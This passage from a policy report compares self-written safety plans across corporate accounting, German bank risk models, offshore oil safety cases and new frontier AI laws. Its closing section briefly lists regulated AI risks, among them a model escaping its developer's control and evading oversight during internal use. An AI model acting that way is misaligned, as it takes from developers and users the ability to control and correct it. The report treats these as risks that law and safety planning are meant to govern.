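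Donelson and colleagues tested whether weak controls are associated with such frauds. They compared auditors' opinions on controls from 2004 to 2007 with frauds that came to light between 2005 and 2010. Fraud later emerged at 2.49% of companies with a reported material weakness, compared with 0.92% of similar companies without one. In a separate analysis that controlled for other differences, the gap was 1.24 percentage points. A reported weakness is therefore a useful warning sign, although more than 97% of the companies that had one were not later found to have committed fraud.

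The link between reported weaknesses and fraud came entirely from company-wide weaknesses, such as a poor internal audit function or too little accounting expertise. The fraud occurred in the same account or process as a reported weakness in only five cases. At the pump company, missing approvals on a few revenue entries would therefore be weak evidence of fraud risk, while a lack of internal auditors able to find them would be stronger evidence.

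Donelson and colleagues interpret the link between control weaknesses and fraud as evidence that weak oversight gives managers an opportunity to commit fraud. The link could also arise because dishonest managers tolerate weak controls. But weaknesses predicted only frauds already under way, not frauds that began later, which fits the opportunity explanation better. Disclosing a weakness might also have prompted an investigation that uncovered the fraud, so the researchers excluded frauds where the legal complaint mentioned the weakness. Their results make it plausible that stronger company-wide controls would reduce fraud, but do not show that the Act reduced it.

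Testing that directly would require knowing how much fraud there is, including undetected fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate the undetected part. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies in 2001. After Enron, all of them had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched their accounts for the next scandal. Other companies faced much less suspicion.

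Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that had begun before December 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. Suppose that such frauds came to light at three in every 100 former Andersen clients and one in every 100 other companies. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, two out of three frauds at the other companies must have stayed hidden. The actual results were close to this. The best estimate is that about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. An average of 3.39% of large companies were committing a securities fraud in any year that someone eventually caught, so the total is:

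3.39% ÷ 0.332 ≈ 10.2%

The confidence interval for this total runs from 7% to 14%. If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds at Andersen's former clients, the true share is higher. The estimate would be too high if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, but they did not stand out on several measures of accounting manipulation from before the collapse. The two groups also had similar rates of newly discovered fraud between 2004 and 2006, once the suspicion had faded.

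The 10% figure is for alleged fraud. It comes from lawsuits that companies settled for at least $3 million, so no court decided whether anyone intended to deceive. A broader measure, which counts accounting misstatements more serious than clerical errors, gives 41% of large companies a year.

Because so much fraud is hidden, the number of known cases is a poor guide to whether a law works. If 10% of companies commit fraud and a third of them are caught, 3.3% of companies are known cases. If a new law reduced fraud to 8% of companies but also raised the chance of detection to a half, known cases would rise to 4%, and the law would seem to have made things worse.

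Dyck and colleagues put the annual cost of fraud to shareholders at $254 billion in 2004 and take the annual cost of complying with the Act to be $19.9 billion. On those figures, the Act would pay for itself if it prevented about one fraud in ten. Most of their data come from before Section 404 took effect, so they cannot tell whether the Act prevented that much fraud.

### The cost of attestation and the exemptions

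Most of the complaints about the Act concern the auditor's opinion on controls, which the Act calls attestation. It requires extra planning and testing, and some of that work costs nearly as much at a small company as at a large one. Congress and the SEC have responded by exempting more companies. GAO sets out the position as of June 2025:

| Company | Management's assessment | Auditor's attestation |
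|---|---|---|
| **Float below $75 million** | Required | Exempt |
| **Float of $75 million to $700 million, revenue below $100 million** | Required | Exempt |
| **Float of $75 million to $700 million, revenue of $100 million or more** | Required | Required |
| **Float of $700 million or more** | Required | Required |
| **Emerging growth company** | Required | Exempt for up to five years |

An emerging growth company is a recently listed company with annual revenue below $1.235 billion that meets certain other criteria. Its exemption overrides the size rules in the other rows.

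Attestation costs less than it did at first. In 2007 the audit regulator let auditors concentrate on the controls that mattered most and combine attestation with the ordinary audit. Coates and Srinivasan report that most respondents to a large SEC survey said such changes had cut their costs by 25% or more. In a small sample that may not represent all public companies, GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption, and generally levelled off afterward.

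Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, weighed these savings against the harm from worse reporting. According to the law blog freewritings.law (2018), they compared the growth of audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies. They estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in fees between 2007 and 2014. Over the same period, companies that failed to report and fix weak controls lost $719 million in operating performance. Their share prices also took longer to reflect the problem, delaying a $935 million fall in market value.

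The two losses should not simply be added, because a delayed fall in the share price mostly shifts a loss from investors who sell early to those who buy too late. The $719 million alone is nearly twice the savings, but it is the harder figure to establish, because a company that neglects its controls may be badly run in other ways. The study does not measure fraud, but it is reasonable evidence that the exemption has a cost to investors beyond the audit fees it saves.

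GAO's own comparison is weaker. In a sample of 100 companies that restated their accounts in 2022 and 2023, 73% of the exempt companies cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. In a sample this small, the gap could be due to chance. The exempt companies might also have been more candid.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much wider exemption. Attestation would apply only to companies that had a float of at least $2 billion in two successive years and had filed reports for at least 60 months, according to the law firm Venable (2026). The SEC estimates that 26.7% of companies would be newly exempt (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*). The law firm Cooley (2026) says that management would still have to assess the controls every year and that the ordinary audit of the accounts would continue.

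The best argument for the proposal is that it would leave most of investors' money covered. Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* reports that the 19.2% of companies that would still need attestation account for 93.5% of all public float. The other companies could spend the savings on their business. US accounting firms could lose more than $400 million in fees (Umesh, 2026, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*), so they have a financial interest in opposing the change. The lost fees come to about $250,000 for each of the roughly 1,600 newly exempt companies, close to the increase GAO measured.

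Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but urges the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form. He argues that Congress designed the exemption for emerging growth companies as a temporary step towards full regulation, and that the proposal would make exemption the permanent default for about 81% of companies. He also questions whether the SEC has the legal authority to do this.

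Dyck and colleagues give some reason for concern about smaller companies. In normal times, only 29% of securities frauds came to light at companies with less than $750 million in assets, compared with 47% at larger ones. But on their other measures, detection was no worse at the smaller companies. In mid-October, the SEC was still finalising the rules on its 2026 agenda (Ouseph, 2026, *SEC Reporting Changes Are Coming. Is Your Infrastructure Ready?*).

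### German banks that measured their own risk

Banking regulators have given firms an even more consequential task than judging their own controls. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Since 2007, an international agreement known as Basel II has allowed large banks to use their own statistical models to decide how much capital they need. The models estimate the chance that a borrower will default within a year. A lower estimate means a lower capital requirement, and banks generally prefer to hold less capital.

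In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied the approach in Germany, where 45 banks adopted it. They examined misreported risk, not fraud, and say explicitly that their study is not about outright manipulation.

The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, two banks could lend to the same company under different rules. Both had to estimate the company's chance of default, but only one bank's estimate affected how much capital it had to hold. The two estimates should have been about equal, since the borrower was the same. Behn and colleagues found that estimates were 22 to 29% lower where capital depended on them. If the bank whose capital didn't depend on its estimate put the chance of default at 0.38%, the other would typically put it at about 0.27 to 0.30%.

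The banks charged interest rates at least as high on these loans, which suggests they did not believe the loans were safer. Underestimates were also larger at banks that were short of capital and had more to gain. Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital requirement for loans under the new system by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

German supervisors had much more control over these models than US regulators have over most hazard plans. They approved every model in advance, and only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years. Banks had to check their models against actual defaults every year. But a large bank might have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and a supervisor could not easily tell a slightly optimistic estimate from an honest one. When the rules changed, the bias appeared in new lending rather than in lower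 estimates for existing loans, which made it harder to detect.

Behn and colleagues suggest that simpler rules with less discretion might work better, even though they measure risk less precisely. The next international agreement, Basel III, kept the banks' models but limited how far a bank can use them to reduce its capital.

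## Offshore oil and gas: the North Sea and the Gulf of Mexico

Britain and the United States differ on whether a regulator must approve an offshore operator's safety plan in advance, and many of the same oil and gas companies work under both systems. In Britain, an operator cannot run a platform until an expert regulator has accepted its safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the platform is safe enough to operate in its setting. In the United States, an operator must write and follow a safety management plan, but nobody has to approve it first. The British system resembles German bank supervision, in which supervisors approved each bank's risk models before the bank could use them to set its capital, while the US system is closer to the country's rules for meat plants and refineries, where no agency approves the HACCP plan or hazard analysis in advance.

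The industry meets both conditions that favour a planning rule. Platforms differ in age, water depth, equipment and reservoir pressure, and the worst accidents are too rare for a regulator to set a limit on them.

### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

Piper Alpha was a production platform in the British North Sea, operated by the US company Occidental. On 6 July 1988 maintenance workers removed a safety valve from one of its two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. They covered the opening with a metal plate and stopped for the night. When the other pump failed that evening, the night shift started the first one, not knowing its valve was missing. Condensate leaked past the plate and exploded.

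Occidental required a written permit for each maintenance job to prevent this kind of mistake. The permits were meant to show the next shift what equipment was out of use. The pump and its valve had separate permits, and the night shift knew only about the one for the pump.

The platform's defences against fire also failed. Its fire-water pumps were set to manual start to protect divers, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, and nobody could reach them to switch them on. Pipelines from neighbouring platforms then ruptured and fed the fire. Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster* reports three further explosions and 167 deaths. Sixty-one men survived, some by jumping 175 feet from the helicopter deck into the sea.

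Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led a two-year public inquiry that made 106 recommendations, according to JPT's *Process Safety Thirty Years After Piper Alpha Disaster*. He found that workers on Piper Alpha often departed from the written permit procedure. He also criticised the Department of Energy, whose inspector had visited the platform the month before the disaster and missed the problem. The department was responsible for encouraging oil production as well as for safety. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Cullen wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants onshore, to take over the department's safety role.

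Cullen's best-known recommendation was the safety case. Earlier rules had specified particular equipment, and an operator could comply with all of them without considering how a fire in one part of the platform might spread to another. The safety case regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE's evaluation of them, with a transition period for existing installations.

### A safety case for a gas leak

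A real safety case covers every major hazard on an installation and can run to hundreds of pages. For a leak from a gas compressor, the main parts might look like this:

| Part | What the operator would cover |
|---|---|
| **Installation** | Where the compressor is, how much gas it holds and how many people work nearby |
| **Hazard** | A worn seal or corroded pipe releases gas, and a spark ignites it |
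| **Risk** | How often gas would leak, how often it would ignite and how many people would die |
| **Safeguards** | Gas detectors, valves that cut off the supply, a blast wall |
| **Escape** | A refuge that keeps out smoke and heat until everyone can leave |
| **Management** | Training, maintenance permits, and steps for isolating a pipe before anyone opens it |
| **Verification** | An independent specialist's checks that the detectors, valves and wall work |

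The operator must also show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In British law, this means it must adopt a further safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose that the compressor leaks once every 20 years, that one leak in 25 ignites, and that an explosion would kill five people on average. The expected number of deaths is:

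0.05 × 0.04 × 5 = 0.01 a year

Over the platform's remaining 20 years, that comes to 0.2 deaths. Faster shut-off valves that halved the risk would prevent 0.1 deaths. At £2 million per death prevented, the valves are worth £200,000. An operator would have to fit them if they cost £150,000, and probably also at £300,000, because a cost somewhat above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. It could reasonably decline a £5 million alternative with the same effect.

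The answer depends on the operator's own estimates. If the operator assumed one leak every 200 years, the estimated benefit of the valves would fall to £20,000, and it could argue against spending £300,000. The operator therefore has an incentive to underestimate risk, as the German banks did.

HSE's specialists can challenge such an assumption before the platform starts work. They might ask why the operator expects fewer leaks than similar compressors have had elsewhere. HSE can withhold acceptance until it is satisfied, and the operator commits an offence if it runs the platform without an accepted case or departs from the procedures in the accepted case. The operator must review the case at least every five years and submit any major revision for acceptance.

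This gives HSE leverage that OSHA did not have at Texas City, because HSE can delay production if an analysis is unconvincing. It also requires regulators who know enough about compressors to recognise an unconvincing one. Some AI developers have since borrowed the safety case format.

### Norway's internal control and worker participation

Norway reached a similar position by a different route. In 1980 the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating platform that housed offshore workers, capsized and killed 123 people. Over the next decade Norway moved away from detailed inspection and towards what it calls internal control. Offshore, the term means a company's system for ensuring it complies with safety law, not the accounting controls in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

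The Norwegian rules mostly set goals and refer to industry standards as one way to meet them. A company that chooses another method must show that the method is at least as safe. Norway does not require a British-style safety case, but an operator needs the regulator's consent before major steps such as drilling an exploration well or starting production. By consenting, the regulator expresses confidence that the company can do the work safely. The company remains responsible for finding and correcting its own violations.

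Workers have a formal role in this system. They elect safety delegates, who can stop work that they believe puts lives in immediate danger. Larger workplaces also have committees with equal numbers of managers and workers. Nationally, unions, employers and the government meet in a Safety Forum and a Regulatory Forum. These groups try to reach a shared view of safety, and the regulator's *Annual Report 2025* describes its yearly risk study as a key source for that view.

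Worker participation partly addresses the regulator's lack of information. A mechanic may know that a valve has been sticking for months even if the risk analysis was based on a working valve, and an elected delegate has more protection than an ordinary employee when raising the problem with managers. Delegates are also on the platform every day, while inspectors visit only occasionally. But workers can share management's interest in keeping a field open, so an outside regulator is still necessary.

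### Deepwater Horizon and the walrus plan

The US oil industry had a management standard long before it was compulsory. The American Petroleum Institute published *Recommended Practice 75* in 1993, and the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore drilling, encouraged companies to adopt it. In 2009 MMS proposed to require four of its elements: hazard analysis, management of change, operating procedures and mechanical integrity (keeping equipment fit for use). MMS's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems for Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas* says the agency chose these four because most offshore accidents were related to them.

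The proposal was still pending on 20 April 2010, when BP was preparing to leave a well that the rig *Deepwater Horizon* had drilled in the Gulf of Mexico. Cement at the bottom of the well had failed to seal it. The crew misread a pressure test that should have revealed the problem, and gas rose to the rig and exploded. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed for closing a well in an emergency, did not stop the flow. Eleven workers died, and oil escaped for 87 days.

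The rig had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work, and company executives were aboard that day partly to congratulate the crew. As at Texas City, the injury record was good even though there was a serious risk of explosion.

BP also had a response plan for a large oil spill in the Gulf, as federal rules required. Its list of sensitive wildlife included walruses, sea otters and sea lions, none of which live there, and its contacts included a scientist who had died several years earlier. Three other oil companies also mentioned walruses in their plans for the Gulf. Someone had evidently copied material about the Arctic without checking it.

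The walruses in BP's spill plan are a clear example of paper compliance. MMS approved the plan anyway, so prior approval did not ensure that anyone had read it critically. The rules for these plans still date from 1997, according to GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, and an update that would incorporate lessons from *Deepwater Horizon* was stalled as of May 2026. GAO also found that the agency responsible was carrying out fewer spill exercises and equipment checks than in 2019, partly because it lacked staff.

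### The SEMS rules of 2010 and 2013

In October 2010 the government issued a broader rule than MMS had proposed. It required Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) and made the industry's voluntary standard mandatory for all oil and gas operations in federal waters (*Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) Fact Sheet*). Operators had to adopt all 13 of the standard's elements by November 2011.

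Much of SEMS, including hazard analysis, management of change and incident investigation, resembles OSHA's rule for chemical plants. Operators must also analyse individual jobs. Before a crew welds a pipe, for example, its supervisor lists each step, its dangers and the precautions, and everyone taking part signs the list.

The National Academies' *Role of BSEE in Evaluating SEMS Programs* notes that the first rule allowed operators to use their own qualified employees as auditors. BSEE is the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which took over offshore safety in 2011. The report warns that how BSEE evaluates SEMS could either help or hinder the development of a safety culture. If inspectors look only for missing signatures, for instance, operators will concentrate on collecting signatures.

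The new duty to plan could not guarantee safe work, as an accident in November 2012 showed. Contractors were welding on a Black Elk Energy platform in the Gulf, a year after the deadline for adopting SEMS. Nobody had properly cleared the connected pipes and tanks of flammable vapour, and the resulting explosion killed three workers.

BSEE revised the rule in April 2013. The current text, in the eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, has 17 elements. The four additions deal with workers' powers and responsibilities:

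- Anyone on a facility may stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal.
- The operator must make clear who has the final say on the facility at all times. That person decides when work can resume.
- Managers must consult employees on the SEMS programme and write a plan for their participation.
- Workers must have a way to report unsafe conditions.

These provisions bring US law closer to Norway's, but managers still write the plan for employee participation, and the rule does not require workers to elect safety delegates.

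The 2013 revision also made audits more independent. An accredited outside company must audit the programme within two years of its start and every three years after that. The leader of the audit team must not be affiliated with the operator, but the other members may be the operator's staff. The operator sends BSEE the audit plan at least 30 days beforehand, and BSEE can change which facilities the auditors visit. Within 60 days of the audit's completion, BSEE must receive the findings and a plan for correcting any deficiencies, including the names of the people responsible for the corrections.

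BSEE reviews applications to drill individual wells but does not approve the SEMS programme in advance. It can inspect a facility, ask staff to demonstrate the procedures, order another audit at the operator's expense, issue fines and begin proceedings to disqualify an operator. In terms of Coglianese and Lazer's model, BSEE can penalise operators both for failing to plan and for failing to carry out the plan.

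The rule's content still comes largely from the industry. An operator's programme must meet the American Petroleum Institute's standard. This draws on engineers who know the work, but it also lets the regulated companies help decide what good management means. BSEE (2025) planned a third revision that would adopt the 2019 edition of the standard, cover the cybersecurity of control systems and change the audit requirements. In June 2026, BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) updated the references to industry documents in its offshore rules.

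### Well-control rules and the merged agency

After *Deepwater Horizon*, the government added prescriptive rules for blowout preventers to its planning requirements. A prescriptive rule makes more sense for this equipment than for all of a platform's operations, because investigators had learned a good deal about how blowout preventers fail and every operator drilling in deep water needs one.

BSEE's main well-control rule, issued in April 2016, set requirements for well design, cementing, blowout preventers and real-time well monitoring. The Trump administration relaxed parts of it in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened some again in 2023. Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026) cites reports that BSEE had granted 1,700 waivers from the 2016 rule by the time it issued the 2019 revision. Some waivers may have been sensible, since one requirement will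 not suit every well. But if a regulator grants that many, the text of the rule is a poor guide to what operators do.

In February 2026 BSEE proposed another revision. Operators would have 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating a blowout preventer failure. They would keep the qualifications of their independent checkers on file instead of sending them to BSEE, and would no longer have to send BSEE the failure reports they already send to a designated third party. The whole industry would save an estimated $434,412 over ten years, or about $43,000 a year (Federal Register, 2026). BSEE expects no effect on safety, but the saving is so small that even a minor loss of useful information could outweigh it.

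A larger change came on 10 July 2026, when the Interior Department ordered BSEE to merge with the bureau that leases offshore areas to oil companies. The government had separated these functions after *Deepwater Horizon*, much as Britain had moved safety regulation out of its energy department after Piper Alpha. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, by the environmental campaign group NRDC, points out that the commission investigating the disaster had found a dangerous conflict of interest in combining the two functions.

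The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* argues that the disaster resulted mainly from operational failures by companies, not from how the old agency was organised. The department expects the merger to remove duplicated management and let experts work where they are most needed. The order keeps revenue collection separate and leaves the SEMS and well-control rules in force. But an agency that also has to promote energy production may be less willing to delay a project over a doubtful safety plan, a change that would not be visible in the text of the rules.

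### Leaks, injuries and major accidents

Every regulator here counts small failures because disasters are so rare. Britain classifies releases of oil and gas as minor, significant or major. Adding up the quarterly figures in OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), from the British offshore industry's trade association, gives these totals:

| Severity | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | 65 | 48 |
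| **Significant** | 27 | 19 |
| **Major** | 0 | 0 |

Most of the fall in total releases, from 92 in 2024 to 67 in 2025, was in minor releases that were reportable only under arrangements from a European directive and did not meet Britain's ordinary reporting criteria. These fell from 30 to 11. Without them, the total fell from 62 to 56. The fall in significant releases could be chance, since two yearly counts of this size would often differ by seven or so even if nothing had changed.

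OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) reports that Britain's offshore industry had gone five years without a major release by the end of 2024. There were none in 2025 either. But personal injury rates rose in 2024, and whether a release counts as major depends partly on judgement. HSE (2025) told an industry meeting that some significant gas releases in 2024 had ended up in a lower category because of where they happened or how likely they were to escalate.

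Norway's figures go back further. Its regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), has studied trends in risk since 1999, after major changes in the industry raised questions about safety. Havtil (2026) reports no major accident on an offshore facility since 1990, excluding helicopter crashes in 1997 and 2016 that killed 25 people in total. Near misses that could have become major accidents declined after 2005 and have been stable since 2013. There were 32 in 2025, or 34 according to the press release.

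Norway recorded five gas or oil leaks above 0.1 kilograms per second in 2025, all in the smallest category, and 15 well-control incidents, one of them serious. It also had 23 serious injuries, or 0.53 per million hours worked, within the normal range for the past decade. These counts cannot show whether Norway is safer than Britain, because the two countries count different things.

Maintenance gives more reason for concern. The backlog of preventive maintenance on Norway's fixed platforms nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, and several facilities had fallen behind on safety-critical work. In Havtil's latest survey, more than 40% of the workers who responded said inadequate maintenance had made safety worse. Only about a quarter of the workforce responded, so the true share could be quite different. A backlog can grow for years before it causes a leak, so the low leak count is no reason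 to ignore it.

The most direct comparison between the Gulf and Europe predates SEMS. The presidential commission on *Deepwater Horizon* reported in 2011 that, from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in US waters had died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, even though many of the same companies operated in both. The gap is too large to dismiss, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of regulation. The Gulf has hurricanes, many small operators and many old platforms, and some of the difference may come from how countries record deaths.

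The effects of SEMS are even harder to isolate. The rule covered every operator in federal waters at almost the same time, so researchers have no exempt group for comparison, like the small companies Iliev used to study Sarbanes-Oxley. The well-control rules, new equipment and the industry's fear of another *Deepwater Horizon* could also have improved safety over the same years.

The same difficulty applies to Britain. Offshore Technology reports that operators spent an estimated £1 billion on upgrades after Piper Alpha. Some of that equipment would have saved lives even without a safety case. Barrell (1992), who ran HSE's offshore safety division, observed in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that it often takes a major accident to focus attention on weak regulation. Before-and-after comparisons therefore tend to make new rules look more effective than they are, because governments adopt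 them just after an unusually bad year and the next few years would probably be better anyway.

### What ten years without a disaster can prove

Suppose that an offshore industry has a 0.1 yearly rate of disasters, or one a decade on average, and that a new regime halves the rate to 0.05. If disasters occur independently, the chance of having none in ten years is:

- **Old rate:** e^(−0.1 × 10) = 0.37
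- **New rate:** e^(−0.05 × 10) = 0.61

Ten years without a disaster are therefore only about 1.65 times as likely if the regime works as if it does nothing (0.61 ÷ 0.37). This likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over the other. Someone who initially thought the regime was as likely to work as not should be about 62% confident that it works after those ten years. A ratio of 20 would require about 60 years without a disaster.

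A single disaster is also weak evidence about the rate. The chance of exactly one disaster in ten years is 0.37 at the old rate and 0.30 at the new one, so one disaster should only slightly reduce confidence that the regime works. Regulators learned far more from the investigation into the causes of *Deepwater Horizon* than from the addition of one more accident to the count.

Norway's longer record is better evidence. At the same assumed rates, the 35 years from 1991 to 2025 without a major accident on a facility give a likelihood ratio of about 5.8 in favour of the lower rate. This does not show that internal control lowered the rate, since drilling technology also improved greatly over those years. Starting the count just after the last accident also makes the record look somewhat better than it would from a date chosen in advance.

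Near misses can show a change much sooner. If a country had 60 a year and a reform cut them to 30, a single year's figures would be enough to rule out chance. The weakness is that the link between near misses and disasters is uncertain. Havtil, for example, assumes that minor structural damage is connected with the most serious structural accidents, because the serious ones are too few to show a trend. A company could fix many small leaks and still leave a rare but catastrophic fault in place.

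### Safety cases as paperwork

A long run without accidents can also make people careless about the analysis. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The defence company BAE Systems had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before.

In his 2009 report, Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have revealed the danger. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and did not tell its customer this at the meeting where it presented the work as complete. Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a document to finish, although its purpose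 was to test that assumption.

Haddon-Cave argued that safety cases in general had become too long, too bureaucratic and too remote from the people who operate the equipment. They also invite error, because an author who sets out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop once there is enough to fill the document. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to encourage authors to look for danger.

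The Montara blowout raised similar doubts about offshore safety cases. In August 2009 a well off north-western Australia began leaking oil and gas, and the operator, PTTEP Australasia, took more than ten weeks to stop it. Australia already required safety cases for offshore facilities, yet the company had not properly tested the cement at the bottom of the well and had installed only one of the two caps planned as further barriers.

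Defenders of safety cases reply that no expert regulator had examined the relevant argument before either failure. The Ministry of Defence both operated the Nimrod and was responsible for approving its safety. At Montara, the national safety regulator accepted the facility's safety case, but a department of the Northern Territory government oversaw the well's design. The official inquiry found that this department had approved the company's plans with too little scrutiny. Australia later made its national regulator responsible for wells too.

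The reply is persuasive about those two cases, and the walrus plan supports it, because the agency approved that plan without looking closely and the approval achieved nothing. But even expert approval has limits. German supervisors examined every bank model in advance and still could not prevent biased estimates. A regulator can also approve a sound plan that workers later ignore.

Britain still has problems with isolation, the sealing off of equipment before maintenance, which went wrong on Piper Alpha. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) identifies isolation failures as one of the main causes of oil and gas releases. Most operators have broadly adequate procedures, but Scott Templeton, a principal inspector, said "people are not following them". HSE learned this from inspections and investigations, not from reading safety cases. At an industry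 meeting in 2025, the RMT union also reported maintenance backlogs and workers who were afraid to raise concerns.

HSE has found problems among senior managers as well. It warned the industry in 2018 that safety standards were stagnating, and between January 2022 and May 2024 it inspected 13 production operators to see how their leaders managed major hazards. *Offshore industry engaging on an unprecedented level, says UK HSE*, published by HSE Review, reports that companies are more engaged but that risks remain. The British regime therefore depends on continued inspection at least as much as on the original acceptance.

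The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) explains more broadly when such rules are suitable. It rejects generic lists of each rule type's advantages and disadvantages, and advises governments to consider the hazard, the industry and the regulator's capacity. Planning rules are most useful for hazards that have many interacting causes and differ from site to site. The study is not fully independent support for Coglianese and Lazer's theory, because Coglianese was a member of its committee (Coglianese 2019, *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*).

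Regulatory capacity is the main obstacle to copying the British system in the Gulf. Commenters whom MMS consulted before its 2009 proposal doubted that the agency had the resources or expertise to approve even one plan per operator, and suggested leaving the task to a third party. The Interior Department now oversees nearly 1,300 offshore structures and carries out about 12,000 inspections a year. Requiring a safety case for every structure would mean hiring many more specialists. The alternative would be to require one only for the deepwater facilities where an accident could do the most damage.

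## What the law now requires of frontier AI developers

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to plan for severe risks from their models. As in the US rules for offshore operators, the developers write the plans themselves and need no approval before they start work.

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal law (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and a negotiated amendment in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

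Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three state laws. The duties in the EU's AI Act have applied to developers since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

### Which developers and which risks

All four regimes start from the computing power used in training, which a developer can estimate before anyone knows what the model can do. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual arithmetic steps. Operations used in later modifications count towards the total. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

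Only a large frontier developer has to write a safety framework. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

These thresholds are easy to apply, but they correspond only loosely to danger. A company with revenue of $400 million could train a model as capable as a larger rival's without being required to have a safety framework. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year from 2027.

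The EU regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The EU sets no minimum revenue for developers. The independent experts who led drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that these rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

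The state laws cover "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
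- escaping the control of its developer or user

The EU code covers similar risks and adds large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

### The four regimes compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for the plan and audit | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
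| **Who must plan** | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| **Contents of the plan** | Ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, security and internal use | Same topics, "in detail" | Same as California | Risk tiers, criteria for acceptable risk, safeguards for each tier, who is responsible |
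| **Duty to follow the plan** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign the code |
| **Prior approval** | No | No | No | No |
| **What the public sees** | Plan and risk summaries for each new model, with redactions | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to address the risk |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
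| **Who checks** | Emergency services office and attorney general, without routine inspections | New office in the financial regulator, without routine inspections | Outside auditor every year, plus the emergency agency and attorney general | EU AI Office, which can demand documents and access to models |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

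The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the EU fine at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### What the state laws ask of a safety framework

A framework under SB 53 must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters. These include setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, choosing safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased models from theft and responding to incidents. The developer must also cover risks from its internal use of a model, such as the model evading oversight.

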